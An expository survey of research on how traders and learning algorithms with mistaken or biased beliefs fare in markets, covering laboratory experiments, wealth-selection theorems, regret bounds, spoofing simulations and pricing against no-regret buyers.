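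Von Beringe and Whitmeyer extend their result to cases where the rival doesn't know the agent's updating rule or the agent applies it erratically, as long as the agent's belief sometimes falls well outside the range of correct beliefs. For example, a rival who asks 0.85 for the contract will sell to agents that overreact strongly, but not to any that update correctly on the adviser's prediction. If no agent overreacts, nobody accepts the offer and he loses no money.

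A rival needs to know how good the agent's information is. If the adviser is right 95% of the time rather than 80%, an agent that pays 0.85 after good news hasn't overpaid, and the rival who sells to it loses 0.10 per contract on average. When a rival sees an agent buying at a high price, he has to decide whether the agent has overreacted or knows more than he does.

### Overconfidence in a laboratory market

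People who are overconfident in their evidence overreact to it, as the managers who overrated their adviser did. In *Overconfidence and Market Performance*, Wang, Friedman and Bowen tested whether this mistake costs people money in a market where nobody designs bets against them.

Wang and colleagues recruited 112 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who traded online in groups of eight. In each of 14 paid rounds, every trader received two units of an asset that would pay 300 points in a good state and 100 in an equally likely bad state. Each trader privately saw two balls from a hidden bag, in which either 60% or 80% of the balls had the colour that matched the true state. Two balls of the "good" colour implied a 0.69 probability of the good state if the figure was 60%, and 0.94 if it was 80%. Traders stated the probability of the good state and the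 value of the asset, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers, and then traded for three minutes through an order book. The researchers classed an answer as overconfident if it was further from the prior than Bayes' rule implies.

In some markets every trader had weak information, in others every trader had strong information, and the rest were mixed, with four traders of each kind. Traders in some mixed markets knew about this split, while in others they knew only that other traders' information might be better or worse than their own. Wang and colleagues call this last arrangement ambiguous and consider it the most realistic. They ran 14 sessions with newcomers and six with people who had performed above average in an earlier session.

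Overconfidence clearly reduced profits only among experienced traders in the ambiguous market. For each point by which they exaggerated the asset's value, their profit was about 4.3 points lower. A ten-point error therefore meant about 43 points less profit, in a round where a trader with no error could expect about 528. Among newcomers in the same kind of market, the estimated reduction was 0.8 points per point of error and could easily have been due to chance.

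Wang and colleagues also report that overconfidence increased experienced traders' profits in both the mixed market with a known split and the market with only weak information. But their regression, as written, measures each effect relative to the effect in the ambiguous market. Adding that baseline back gives a gain of about 0.7 points per point of overconfidence in the known mixed market, and a loss of about 1.4 in the weak-information market. The evidence that overconfidence raises profits is therefore weak. It also comes from only two experienced sessions for each arrangement, and the regression explains just 9% of the variation in overconfident traders' profits.

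Closing prices generally underreacted, staying too close to 200 given what the eight traders knew between them. In the experienced sessions, greater average overconfidence moved prices closer to the correct value when traders knew about the split, and further away when they didn't. Wang and colleagues suggest that people with weak information paid more attention to market prices when they knew others were better informed.

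All eight traders in the experiment faced the same order book, and nobody knew how any particular trader updated their beliefs. An overconfident trader could still profit by buying below the asset's true value, just as an inaccurate forecaster can beat the market. Overconfident traders also didn't trade more often, so they avoided one common way of losing money.

The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that irrational traders do badly in markets, so they either learn to act more rationally or lose their place to others who do. Wang and colleagues tested for this learning by asking traders, before and after each market, how they expected their profits to rank. Trading had no substantial effect on how far they overestimated their rank. The researchers couldn't run the same test on beliefs about the asset, because the traders' combined information usually made the true state almost certain,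 which left little room to measure overconfidence after trading.

### Traders who back away

People who reason badly may also notice that market prices conflict with their own estimates. *Asset Pricing and Asymmetric Reasoning* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2012) studied how traders respond when this happens. The experiment had nine sessions of 20 students each, at Caltech, UCLA and the University of Utah, and used card games based on the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle that most people get wrong.

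One game starts with a heart, a diamond, a club and a spade. A computer discards one card unseen and then reveals another, which is never the heart. It picks one of the remaining two at random as the last card. Red Stock pays $0.50 if the last card is red, and Black Stock pays $0.50 if it is black. Students trade for three minutes before the computer discards and reveals the cards, and for three minutes afterwards.

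The initial probability that the last card is red is 7/12, or about 0.58, because the rule protects the heart from being revealed and so makes it more likely than the other cards to be last. Many people would put the probability at one half. If the computer reveals a black card, the probability of red rises to 11/16, or about 0.69. Somebody who treats the three unseen cards as equally likely gets 0.67.

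Asparouhova and colleagues propose that traders whose answers are far from the market price stop trusting their own reasoning, but don't trust the price either. These traders treat the odds as unknown and try to hold equal numbers of Red and Black, so that their total payoff is the same whatever the last card is. Their demand no longer depends on the price, so their mistaken beliefs have little influence on the price.

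Prices can change a lot when mistaken traders stop trading. Suppose the true probability of red is 0.7 and one trader in five calculates it correctly, while the others' beliefs are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.7. If everybody trades on their own belief, the model in the paper gives a price of 0.50 for a contract that pays 1 on red. If the mistaken traders whose beliefs are more than 0.08 away from the price stop trading, about 37% of traders remain active and the price is about 0.68.

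The researchers identified the traders who had backed away by comparing minute-by-minute changes in each person's holdings with the price. Usually only a minority bought less as the price rose, and in some games one person or none did. In the six sessions with equal total supplies of Red and Black, prices were closer to the correct values when more traders responded to the price.

This pattern could also appear if the unresponsive traders were acting at random. The other three sessions tested this by supplying more Black than Red, so somebody had to hold an unbalanced portfolio. The unresponsive traders held more balanced portfolios than the rest, which the theory predicts but random trading would not produce. The version Asparouhova and colleagues published in 2015 reports the same two results.

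In an earlier Monty Hall experiment, Brian Kluger and Steve Wyatt found that prices were correct if at least two of six traders reasoned correctly. They attributed this to competition between the traders who knew the answer. Asparouhova and colleagues object that the traders who were wrong also competed with one another, which should have pushed prices towards the wrong answer. They argue instead that the mistaken traders largely withdrew.

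Backing away limits a trader's exposure to the cards, but it can still be expensive. Some students started with nine units of Black and no Red, and the rules prevented them from selling Black. They could balance their holdings only by buying Red, and a trader who wants balance at any price can overpay badly. In one Utah session with very few responsive traders, Red stayed near $0.45 in almost every game, although in the game above it was worth about $0.29 before the computer revealed a card. The price responded properly only when the revealed cards made it certain that the last card would be red.

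## How small errors cost wealth over many rounds

In Wang and colleagues' laboratory market, every trader received a fresh supply of the asset each round, so someone who lost money in one round could still trade as much as anyone else in the next. Investors outside the laboratory can trade only with what their earlier trades left them. If a mistaken belief puts an agent about 2% further behind a rival each round, the gap is hard to notice at first, but after 100 rounds the agent will typically own about a tenth of the pair's combined wealth.

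This kind of compounding underlies the market selection hypothesis, the idea that traders with accurate beliefs gradually take over a market's wealth and so determine its prices. *Rationality and Asset Prices under Belief Heterogeneity* (Giachini, 2018) traces the idea to Alchian's argument about irrational traders and to a similar one that Milton Friedman made in 1953. If Alchian and Friedman were right, prices could be accurate even if most traders started with poor beliefs. Easley and colleagues test the idea in a market with both Bayesians and no-regret learners.

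### Betting in proportion to beliefs

Suppose a regulator rules on one drug each round and approves 70% of them, at random. As before, each agent spreads all its wealth over the contracts. Here there are two, one that pays 1 if the drug is approved and one that pays 1 if it is refused. Each contract's price is the average share of wealth that agents bet on it, weighted by their wealth. If two agents start with equal wealth and put 70% and 60% of it on approval, the approval contract costs 0.65 and the refusal contract costs 0.35.

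The agents in the model want their wealth to grow as fast as possible, so they maximise the expected logarithm of their growth. An agent's wealth is multiplied by the fraction it put on the winning contract, divided by that contract's price. Each agent takes prices as given and chooses only the fractions, so its best choice is to match each fraction to the probability it gives that outcome. Economists call this the Kelly rule. The rule puts all of an agent's wealth into contracts, but some of that wealth is safe because a pair of contracts, one on each outcome, always pays 1. At these prices, the agent that gives approval a probability of 0.7 in effect keeps about 86% of its wealth safe and stakes 14% on approval.

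If the regulator approves the drug, the first agent's wealth is multiplied by 0.70/0.65 and the second's by 0.60/0.65, so the ratio of the first agent's wealth to the second's rises by a factor of 0.70/0.60, or 7/6. If the regulator refuses, the ratio is multiplied by 0.30/0.40, or 3/4. Neither factor depends on the price, which cancels, or on who else is in the market.

After 100 rounds with 70 approvals and 30 refusals, the ratio grows to (7/6)^70 × (3/4)^30, which is about 8.7. The agent that believes 0.6 is left with about 10% of the two agents' combined wealth.

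### The price of a wrong probability

Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into a sum, and the average loss per round is then the relative entropy of the agent's belief. With true probabilities q_s and an agent that puts a fraction a_s on each state s, it is

I = Σ_s q_s × ln(q_s / a_s).

For a belief of 0.6, this gives a loss of 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.022. The loss is zero only when the belief is correct. The table gives the loss for several fixed beliefs and the time an agent with each belief takes to fall from half the wealth to a tenth against an agent that believes 0.7.

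| Fixed belief (truth 0.7) | Log wealth lost per round | Rounds until a typical share of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.0002 | 9,300 |
| 0.65 | 0.006 | 390 |
| 0.60 | 0.022 | 102 |
| 0.50 | 0.082 | 27 |
| 0.80 | 0.028 | 78 |
| 0.90 | 0.154 | 14 |

The loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so halving a small error cuts the loss to about a quarter. Overconfidence is particularly expensive. Beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5 are equally far from the truth, but an agent that believes 0.9 loses nearly twice as much because it has so little money on refusal when a refusal comes. After 30 rounds, that agent's typical share is about 1%. An agent that puts nothing on refusal loses all its money at the first one and has nothing left to bet.

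These results are typical, but luck can obscure them for a long time. The agent with a belief of 0.6 is ahead after 100 rounds if there are 65 approvals or fewer, which happens about one time in six. Even the agent at 0.9 has about an 8% chance of being ahead after 30 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the 0.6 agent's chance of being ahead is well below 1%.

An agent with an incorrect belief can still take over the market if its belief is more accurate than everyone else's. In a market with just the agents at 0.6 and 0.9, the one at 0.6 gains about 0.13 in log wealth per round, so the long-run price is close to 0.6. Giachini describes this as a second-best outcome, in which nobody knows the truth but prices come to reflect the most accurate belief available. Until then, prices also respond to recent results. In the market with beliefs of 0.7 and 0.6, an approval shifts wealth to the agent that bet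 more on approval, so the price rises slightly above 0.65, and a refusal lowers it.

### Regret decides who survives

A learning agent changes its belief as results come in, so no single figure describes its loss per round. Easley and colleagues instead use regret, the amount by which the agent's log wealth falls short of what the best fixed split of its money, chosen in hindsight, would have produced. If the regulator approves 68 of 100 drugs, the best fixed split is 68% on approval. An agent that always put 70% on approval has a regret of about 0.09, and one that always put 60% has about 1.37.

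Both regrets use the same benchmark, so the difference between them, about 1.28, equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two agents' wealth if they started with equal wealth. This equality holds after any number of rounds and for any way of choosing the bets. An agent therefore survives only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a fixed amount. If the gap grows without limit, however slowly, the agent's share of wealth goes to zero.

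This is a harder test than the one computer scientists usually apply. They call an algorithm successful if its regret per round shrinks to zero, and the total regret of the best algorithms for this problem grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. But suppose one agent has a total regret of 2 × ln(T) and another has ln(T). After 10,000 rounds, the first has fallen behind by less than 0.001 per round on average, yet it has only one ten-thousandth of the second agent's wealth.

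Even an agent that knows the true probabilities has some regret, because the actual frequencies never match them exactly. Easley and colleagues show that, on average, this regret stays bounded however long the market runs. It approaches (S − 1)/2, where S is the number of states, so with two states it is about 0.5. An agent whose regret stays within a constant of this level can therefore survive against any competitor that doesn't know the outcomes in advance.

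### Bayesians with the true hypothesis, and without it

A Bayesian can do this if it starts with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth. Suppose it gives equal weight to approval rates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. It then invests exactly like a fund that splits its money equally among three managers, who each bet according to a different hypothesis and never share their winnings. The weight that Bayes' rule gives a hypothesis always equals its manager's share of the fund.

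The manager who believes 0.7 started with a third of the money, so the fund always has at least a third of what it would have had if it had known the truth from the beginning. Learning therefore costs the fund at most ln(3), about 1.1 in log wealth, however long the market lasts. If a no-regret learner's regret keeps growing, its share of wealth shrinks toward zero when it competes against this Bayesian fund.

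An agent loses more wealth while learning if it has to consider every possible probability. After t rounds, an estimate based on past frequencies has a typical error proportional to 1/√t. The loss per round depends on the square of the error, so it falls in proportion to 1/t, and the total loss grows with the logarithm of t. A Bayesian who gives some weight to every approval rate between 0 and 1 loses wealth at this rate, as does a no-regret learner. When either competes with a Bayesian whose short list of candidate probabilities includes the true one, its share of wealth shrinks toward zero.

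A short list of hypotheses that leaves out the truth is much worse. If the hypotheses are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, the Bayesian becomes almost certain of 0.8, because that hypothesis has the lowest relative entropy. It then loses about 0.028 per round, so its total loss grows in proportion to T. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly, so the Bayesian's share of wealth eventually falls to zero. Its share also falls to zero if the closest hypothesis is 0.69.

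### Random errors in weighing the evidence

A Bayesian with the right hypothesis can still fail if it weighs evidence inconsistently. Easley and colleagues consider an agent with two hypotheses, one of them true. Correct updating adds the new evidence to the old on a logarithmic scale, but their agent makes a small error at each step. Half the time it multiplies the new evidence by 1 + h and the old by 1 − h, and half the time it does the reverse.

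These errors multiply, so they don't cancel over time. If h is 0.1, one error in each direction leaves the old evidence with 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of its proper weight. After 1,000 rounds with equal numbers of each, less than 1% of the original weight remains. The agent gradually forgets old evidence, so its belief depends mainly on recent rounds and keeps changing with them. Its regret grows in proportion to T, and any learner that converges to the truth drives the agent out of the market.

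The theorem covers errors of any size but doesn't give the rate at which the agent loses money, which depends heavily on h. With errors of 1%, old evidence takes almost 14,000 rounds to lose half its weight. If the two hypotheses are 0.7 and 0.6, that much recent evidence leaves the agent almost certain of the truth nearly all the time, so its loss in a typical round is negligible. The result therefore matters mainly when errors are large or the hypotheses are hard to tell apart.

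### How long a slightly wrong agent lasts

A Bayesian with a nearly correct hypothesis can do well for some time, because it settles on that hypothesis quickly while its competitor is still learning. Easley and colleagues estimate how long it can expect to hold more than half the market. If its best hypothesis is wrong by e, it loses at least 2e² per round on average. It keeps its lead until its total loss equals the competitor's regret.

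The table gives their upper limits on this time for three kinds of competitor. It also shows the same method applied to the drug market. The competitor's regret is measured relative to that of an agent that knows the truth.

| Competitor's regret | Order of the limit | Agent at 0.60 leads for about | Agent at 0.69 leads for about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, here ln(3) | 1/e² | 50 rounds | 4,700 rounds |
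| Logarithmic, here ½ × ln(T) | 1/e³ | 110 rounds | 21,000 rounds |
| √T | 1/e⁴ | 2,100 rounds | 18 million rounds |

The middle limit is loose. It allows the time to grow a thousandfold when the error shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, but in this example the time grows by a factor of about 190. The last row shows that against a slow competitor, an agent that is wrong by one percentage point could trade for its entire existence without losing its lead.

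The limits depend on a competitor's actual regret. Computer scientists usually prove worst-case guarantees for their algorithms, and an algorithm may learn much faster than its guarantee implies when the approval rate is constant. The mistaken agent would then lose its lead sooner.

Easley and colleagues simulated a million rounds of competition between a Bayesian and a no-regret learner. The true probability was 0.7, and the Bayesian's hypotheses were 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. The learner used UCB (upper confidence bound), a method that tries several options and favours those whose results so far suggest they could be the best. In the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held at least half the wealth about half the time. In the second half of the simulation, the learner held almost all the wealth almost all the time.

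The contest was somewhat uneven because the learner's options (0.7, 0.9 and 0.3) included the correct answer and the Bayesian's didn't. When both had the same three options, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the Bayesian drove the learner out of the market.

Two Bayesians can coexist if both have the true hypothesis. In another simulation, one had three hypotheses and the other had the same three and a fourth. Each gave its hypotheses equal weight, so the first began with a third of its weight on the truth and the second with a quarter. By the fund argument, their wealth settles at a ratio of 4 to 3, or 57% to 43%. Two UCB learners with the same lists ended up roughly level, because they keep experimenting at random and the early gap disappears among later gains and losses.

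### Where the argument stops

Every agent in this market takes prices as given, whereas a large trader on a real exchange moves the price against itself and may also trade to influence others. Markets must also be complete, meaning that agents can bet on every state, either directly or by combining other assets. If nobody offers a suitable contract on a drug's approval, a trader with better beliefs about it can't take money from those with worse ones.

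Easley and colleagues expect results like theirs only where payoffs compound, meaning that today's profits determine how much an agent can invest or bid tomorrow. They point out that slow learners needn't disappear from markets for ordinary goods. A seller that sets its prices slightly wrong may earn less than its rivals every month and still make a profit.

An agent's share of wealth also depends on how much it saves, so a less accurate agent can win by saving more. Suppose the agent that believes 0.6 reinvests 99% of its wealth each round and the agent that believes 0.7 reinvests 96%, with each spending the rest. The first gains about 0.031 per round from saving more and loses only 0.022 from its mistaken belief, so it takes over the market. The theorems rule this out by assuming that all agents save at the same rate.

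The approval rate must also stay constant. Suppose a Bayesian with hypotheses of 0.75 and 0.25 watches 2,000 rounds at a rate of 0.75, then 1,000 at 0.25. By the end it has seen about 1,750 approvals and 1,250 refusals, so it still strongly favours 0.75. It loses about 0.55 per round throughout the last 1,000 rounds, even though the correct rate was one of its two hypotheses. Easley and colleagues propose two modified learning rules, one for such changes and one for a misspecified prior.

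### Noise traders and overconfident survivors

Some traders with wrong beliefs may grow richer than rational ones. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models noise traders who misjudge how variable returns are but don't affect prices. These traders can earn higher expected returns than rational investors who are equally risk-averse. Even though they take excessive risks and spend more, the probability that they eventually hold a high share of all wealth can be close to one.

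For example, suppose shares return 6% a year more than cash on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. A cautious investor puts half their money in shares. A noise trader who dislikes risk equally, but thinks the variance is half its true value, puts everything in shares. Long-run growth is roughly the average return minus half the variance of the portfolio, so the cautious investor's wealth grows 2.5 percentage points a year faster than cash, and the noise trader's grows 4 points faster. If they spend equal proportions of their wealth, the noise trader is about four and a half times as rich after a century.

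The rational investor in this example prefers a safer portfolio to faster growth, which isn't a mistake. Agents in Easley and colleagues' market care only about growth and already take the amount of risk that maximises it, so a rival can't outgrow them by misjudging the odds. De Long and colleagues conclude only that the case against noise traders' survival is less clear than people suppose.

Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) studied economies in which everyone's trades affect prices and people spend part of their wealth over time. According to *Under-reaction* (Massari, 2025), they confirmed the market selection hypothesis when markets are complete and the Bayesian agents eventually learn the truth. In that setting, an agent vanishes if another is more accurate and at least as patient. This holds whatever the agents' attitudes to risk, but it assumes that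 the economy's total income stays within fixed limits.

*Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) finds that in a growing economy the less risk-averse agent survives, after an adjustment for how far people compare their consumption with a general standard of living. The agents also follow a public signal about economic growth, and some misjudge how informative it is. When all err in the same direction, the one with the most accurate estimate survives. But an agent that wrongly dismisses a useful signal as noise can outlast one that greatly overrates it.

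### Underreaction when every hypothesis is wrong

Massari gives a stronger defence of underreaction. He compares two agents with the same information, hypotheses and patience. One is a Bayesian. The other moves only a fixed fraction of the way each round towards the weights that Bayes' rule would give. He proves that this second agent never vanishes against the Bayesian, whatever sequence of events occurs.

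If the true hypothesis is among those the agents consider, the Bayesian and the underreacting agent both learn it and survive, but underreaction may leave the second agent permanently poorer. If both have logarithmic preferences and start with equal wealth, then with two equally weighted hypotheses and the parameter a = 0.2, Massari's bound guarantees only that the underreacting agent keeps at least 1/32 of the Bayesian's wealth.

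The underreacting agent can do better than survive when none of the probabilities the agents consider is correct. In Massari's example, an event has a true probability of 0.5, and the agents consider only 0.4 and 0.7. The Bayesian becomes almost certain of 0.4, the closer of the two, and loses about 0.02 per round. Putting two thirds of the weight on 0.4 and one third on 0.7 would give exactly 0.5, but Bayesian updating doesn't converge to a mixture.

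Once the weight on 0.7 is small, Bayes' rule multiplies it by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, when the event occurs and by 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, when it doesn't. One of each leaves 0.875 of the original weight, so the weight keeps shrinking. The underreacting agent with a = 0.2 makes only a fifth of the Bayesian change, so its factors are 1.15 and 0.9. One of each gives 1.035, so the weight recovers. This agent therefore keeps giving weight to both hypotheses, and its predictions are between 0.4 and 0.6 most of the time. They are more accurate on average than the Bayesian's, so the Bayesian's share of wealth falls toward zero.

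This requires strong enough underreaction (*a* below two thirds in the example) and some mixture of the hypotheses that is more accurate than any one of them. If the true probability were 0.3, both hypotheses' probabilities would be too high, and mixing them wouldn't help.

Massari's theorem compares the underreacting agent only with a Bayesian who has the same hypotheses. The underreacting agent's predictions never settle at 0.5, so a no-regret learner that converges to 0.5 would drive it out as well. Other forms of misspecification may also favour other rules. In *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*, Bottazzi compares four learning processes in two misspecified settings and reports that they are generally difficult to rank.

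### Choosing to underreact

An agent that survives isn't necessarily better off along the way. Bottazzi and Giachini (2022), in *Strategically biased learning in market interactions*, ask whether traders would choose to underreact if they could decide before trading began. Two otherwise identical traders start with equal weight on two possible probabilities of an event, 0.3 and 0.8. Each trader picks Bayes' rule, moderate underreaction (moving halfway to the Bayesian weights) or strong underreaction (moving a tenth of the way). The table gives the payoffs for each pair of choices, measured as the utility gains the traders expect under their own beliefs.

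| First trader | Second trader: Bayes' rule | Second trader: moderate | Second trader: strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0, 0 | 0.039, 0.029 | 0.177, 0.171 |
| Moderate | 0.029, 0.039 | 0, 0 | 0.076, 0.087 |
| Strong | 0.171, 0.177 | 0.087, 0.076 | 0, 0 |

Two traders with the same rule always agree, so they have no reason to trade. Bayes' rule and strong underreaction are each the best reply to the other. In the two equilibria without randomization, one trader uses Bayes' rule and the other strongly underreacts. In a third, each trader picks between those two rules at random, choosing Bayes' rule about 51% of the time.

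Underreaction is attractive here because it creates disagreement, from which each trader expects to profit. That expectation doesn't depend on the event's true probability. When Bottazzi and Giachini simulated actual outcomes, strong underreaction reduced a trader's average utility if the true probability was 0.35 or 0.75. The trader started with a belief of 0.55 and revised it so slowly that its rival profited in the meantime. When the true probability was 0.5, the starting belief was already close, and underreacting more than the rival helped.

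In these simulations, each round counts 5% less than the one before, so the first 14 rounds carry about half the total weight. A slow learner may stay in the market indefinitely and still lose most of what it cares about before its beliefs improve.

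## Rivals who steer what an agent learns

In Easley and colleagues' market, the regulator approves 70% of drugs whatever the traders do, so a trader can learn the approval rate just by counting approvals over time. Real traders also learn from their competitors' orders, bids and prices, which a competitor can choose in order to influence what others learn.

The managers' adviser has correctly predicted 80% of rulings. Suppose a rival who wants to sell approval contracts secretly pays the adviser to predict approval every time. The prediction now carries no information, so the correct probability of approval is still 0.5. The managers apply Bayes' rule to the adviser's past record, move to 0.8 and will pay up to 0.80 for a contract worth 0.50. Their arithmetic is correct, but their hypotheses leave out the possibility that somebody has bought the adviser. If they had allowed a 30% chance of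 that, they would have moved only to 0.66, but they would also underreact whenever the adviser was honest.

### Orders placed to mislead

Traders who read an order book usually take a large buy order as a sign that somebody wants to buy. A spoofer posts such orders, intending to cancel them before anyone accepts. Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated this in a market for one security, whose true value fluctuates around 100,000 over 10,000 time steps. Each of the 28 or 65 ordinary traders arrives about once every 200 steps, sees a noisy estimate of the value and posts an order to buy or sell one unit. The traders also have private reasons to hold more or less of the security, so a trade can benefit both sides.

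All of them estimate the value by Bayesian updating. Some ignore the order book and add a random profit margin to their estimate. The others, the learners, use recent orders to judge how likely each price is to be accepted, and pick the price with the highest expected profit. To judge a bid at some price, a learner counts the successful bids and the offers to sell at or below that price. It then divides this count by the sum of the count and the number of failed bids at or above that price. If the count is six and there are four failed bids, the estimate is 0.6. If spoof orders add the equivalent of 20 more failed bids, the estimate drops to 0.2, and the learner decides it must bid higher.

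The spoofer arrives at step 1,000 and keeps an order to buy 200 units just below the best buying price. Genuine orders on the buy side average 12 units in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one. Whenever the best price changes, the spoofer cancels and reposts its order before anyone else can act, so nobody sells to it.

Wang and Wellman first studied a market without a spoofer, in which ordinary traders could choose among seven strategies that ignore the order book and four that learn from it. They looked for mixtures of strategies in which no trader would gain by switching. These mixtures included learning strategies in 16 of the 18 settings, which differed in the number of traders, the volatility of the value and the noise in the estimates. The learners generally made prices more accurate and increased the traders' total gains.

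When the spoofer joined, prices rose in every setting that included learners. The rise was at most a few tens of points on a value of about 100,000, and it was larger in the smaller market. It faded over time where learners were in the minority but grew where they were in the majority, because each learner's higher bid looked to the others like further evidence of demand.

Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in an extended study with the same title, report how spoofing changed the traders' gains. In the smaller market, learners together lost 184 on average, while traders who ignored the book gained 19. In the larger market, learners lost 238 and the others gained 40. The learners' losses were about 1% and 0.5% of the maximum total gain possible for all traders. Because this spoofer never trades, payments between the other traders cancel out, so the net loss must come from units that ended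 up with traders who valued them less.

### What the spoofer earns, and what happens next

Wang and Wellman measured the spoofer's profit by giving it a simple trading plan. It buys one unit below the average value, waits 1,000 steps and sells above the average. Without spoofing, this plan earned an average of 201.8 in the smaller market and 46.3 in the larger one. With spoofing during the wait, it earned 206.1 and 50.5. Spoofing added only about 4 per unit, far less than it cost the learners.

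The ordinary traders then chose their strategies again, knowing that a spoofer was present. Fewer of them learned from the order book, but in most settings some still did, because the genuine orders in it remained useful, and the spoofer could still mislead them. Total gains were generally lower than without spoofing but higher than in markets with no learners. However, the traders had only 11 strategies to choose from, and a better way of learning might have changed the outcome. In preliminary tests, learners that gave more weight to recent orders were harder to fool, because a spoofer's frequent cancellations then counted as rejected bids.

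*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) reports a similar result from a simulation with a different kind of learner. Ten fast traders predicted short-term price changes from the balance of buy and sell orders, while 1,000 others didn't use the order book this way. Spoofing was profitable and harmed the fast traders, and larger spoof orders harmed them more, up to a limit.

### Risks for the spoofer

The assumption that the spoofer always reacts in time removes its main financial risk. If another trader sold it all 200 units and it had to resell them for one point less each, it would lose 200 points, which is the extra profit from about 47 successful one-unit spoofs. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that spoofing was much less profitable, and did less harm to other traders, when the market was highly liquid.

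An exchange can make spoofing riskier by hiding part of the order book. Wang, Hoang and colleagues tested markets that concealed the best one, two or four price levels on each side. The spoofer then has to place its orders further from the best price, where they mislead less, and can't see how many genuine orders are ahead of them. Learning usually remained worthwhile when one or two levels were hidden, but the share of learners could fall sharply when four were. The researchers also tested a spoofer that finds hidden prices by posting small test orders. It needed several attempts per time step to come out ahead, and other traders accepted some of its test orders, leaving it with units it hadn't meant to buy.

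Spoofing is illegal in the United States. The Dodd-Frank Act defines it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020). In 2015, the Department of Justice charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with 22 criminal counts. He allegedly used a program to place about $200 million of orders betting that the market would fall, and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them.

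Intent is hard to prove, because honest traders cancel orders too. According to one study cited by Wang, Hoang and colleagues, traders on Nasdaq cancel 95% of limit orders, and half of all orders last less than a second. Some economists have proposed a fee for cancelling, but critics reply that it would also discourage the traders who keep markets liquid. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, add that a learning algorithm can start to manipulate the order book without anyone intending it, and that conditions on Nasdaq favour this.

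### Selling to a buyer that follows averages

A rival who knows how an agent learns can also steer it with genuine offers. Many standard no-regret learners mostly pick whichever option has the best average payoff so far. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) calls such algorithms mean-based. Formally, if one option's total payoff so far trails another's by more than γT, a mean-based algorithm picks the trailing option with probability at most γ. Here T is the number of rounds, and γ shrinks to zero as T grows.

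Here is their main example, adapted to four buying programs and 12 rounds. Each round, a seller can supply one item to each program. The item is worth 0.25 to two of the programs, 0.50 to the third and 1 to the fourth. A program either bids 1 or stays out, and it learns the price only after bidding. Search advertising auctions are similar, since search engines rarely publish how they set minimum prices.

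If the seller always charges 0.25, all four programs buy and it earns 1 per round. It earns the same by selling to two of them at 0.50 or to one at 1, so the best fixed price brings in 12 over the 12 rounds. Instead, the seller gives the item away for six rounds and then charges 1. The table shows each program's total payoff from bidding, compared with zero for staying out.

| Round | Price | Total if worth 0.25 | Total if worth 0.50 | Total if worth 1 | Seller's revenue |
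|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 | 0 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.50 | 6.00 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | Stays out | 1.50 | 6.00 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | Stays out | 1.00 | 6.00 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 | Stays out | 0.50 | 6.00 | 2 |
| 12 | 1 | Stays out | 0 | 6.00 | 2 |

The seller earns 16, a third more than at the best fixed price. The first three programs end with 0. None of them has any regret, since always bidding would have left the first two at −3 and the third at 0, and never bidding would have left all three at 0.

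The extra revenue depends on buyers having different values. If all four programs valued the item at 0.50, the seller would earn the same from six payments of 1 as from 12 payments of 0.50. When values differ, a fixed price either turns away the low-value buyers or undercharges the others. The free rounds let the seller recover from each of the first three programs everything the item has been worth to it. Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller who offers more bidding levels, with differently timed free periods, can collect almost the full value of the items in the long run, which here would be close to 24. The seller can do this without knowing how buyers' values are distributed.

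The scheme works only on programs that will bid more than the item is worth to them. If they never do, the seller can still earn 14 by lowering its minimum bid over time. It accepts only bids of 0.50 for the first four rounds, then also accepts 0.25. The program that values the item at 1 keeps paying 0.50 to the end, because a bid of 0.25 won nothing in the early rounds and its total profit doesn't catch up until round 12.

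A buyer who keeps paying 1 for something worth 0.50 can't tell whether the expensive rounds are a temporary anomaly. Braverman and colleagues argue that this behavior is obviously foolish only to somebody who knows the price will stay at 1.

Competition would help the buyers more than patience does. Suppose a second seller always charges 0.25, and the programs keep track of what each seller's offer would have earned them. By the end of round 8, the second seller's total has caught up with the first's for every program, so they all leave the first seller, whose revenue falls from 16 to 8.

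### A guarantee that limits the rival

Ordinary regret compares an agent's result with that of a single choice repeated in every round. Swap regret measures how much the agent would have gained by replacing one of its choices with another every time it made the first. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) use a small game in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* to show how different the two can be. The table gives the rival's payoff first and the learner's second.

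| Rival's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the rival could earn per round by announcing its strategy and letting the learner respond as well as possible. Here it is zero. If the rival played Bottom more than half the time, the learner would choose Mid and the rival would lose 2. If the rival played Bottom less often, its average payoff would be zero or less whatever the learner chose.

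The rival does much better against a mean-based learner. Over 100 rounds, the rival plays Top for the first 50, and the learner settles on Left. The rival then switches to Bottom, and Left soon loses its small lead. Mid is now the best reply, but its total is −50 after the first half and rises by only 1 per round. Right's total is zero, so the learner plays Right for almost all of the second half. The rival earns 2 in each of those rounds, which averages about 1 per round over all 100.

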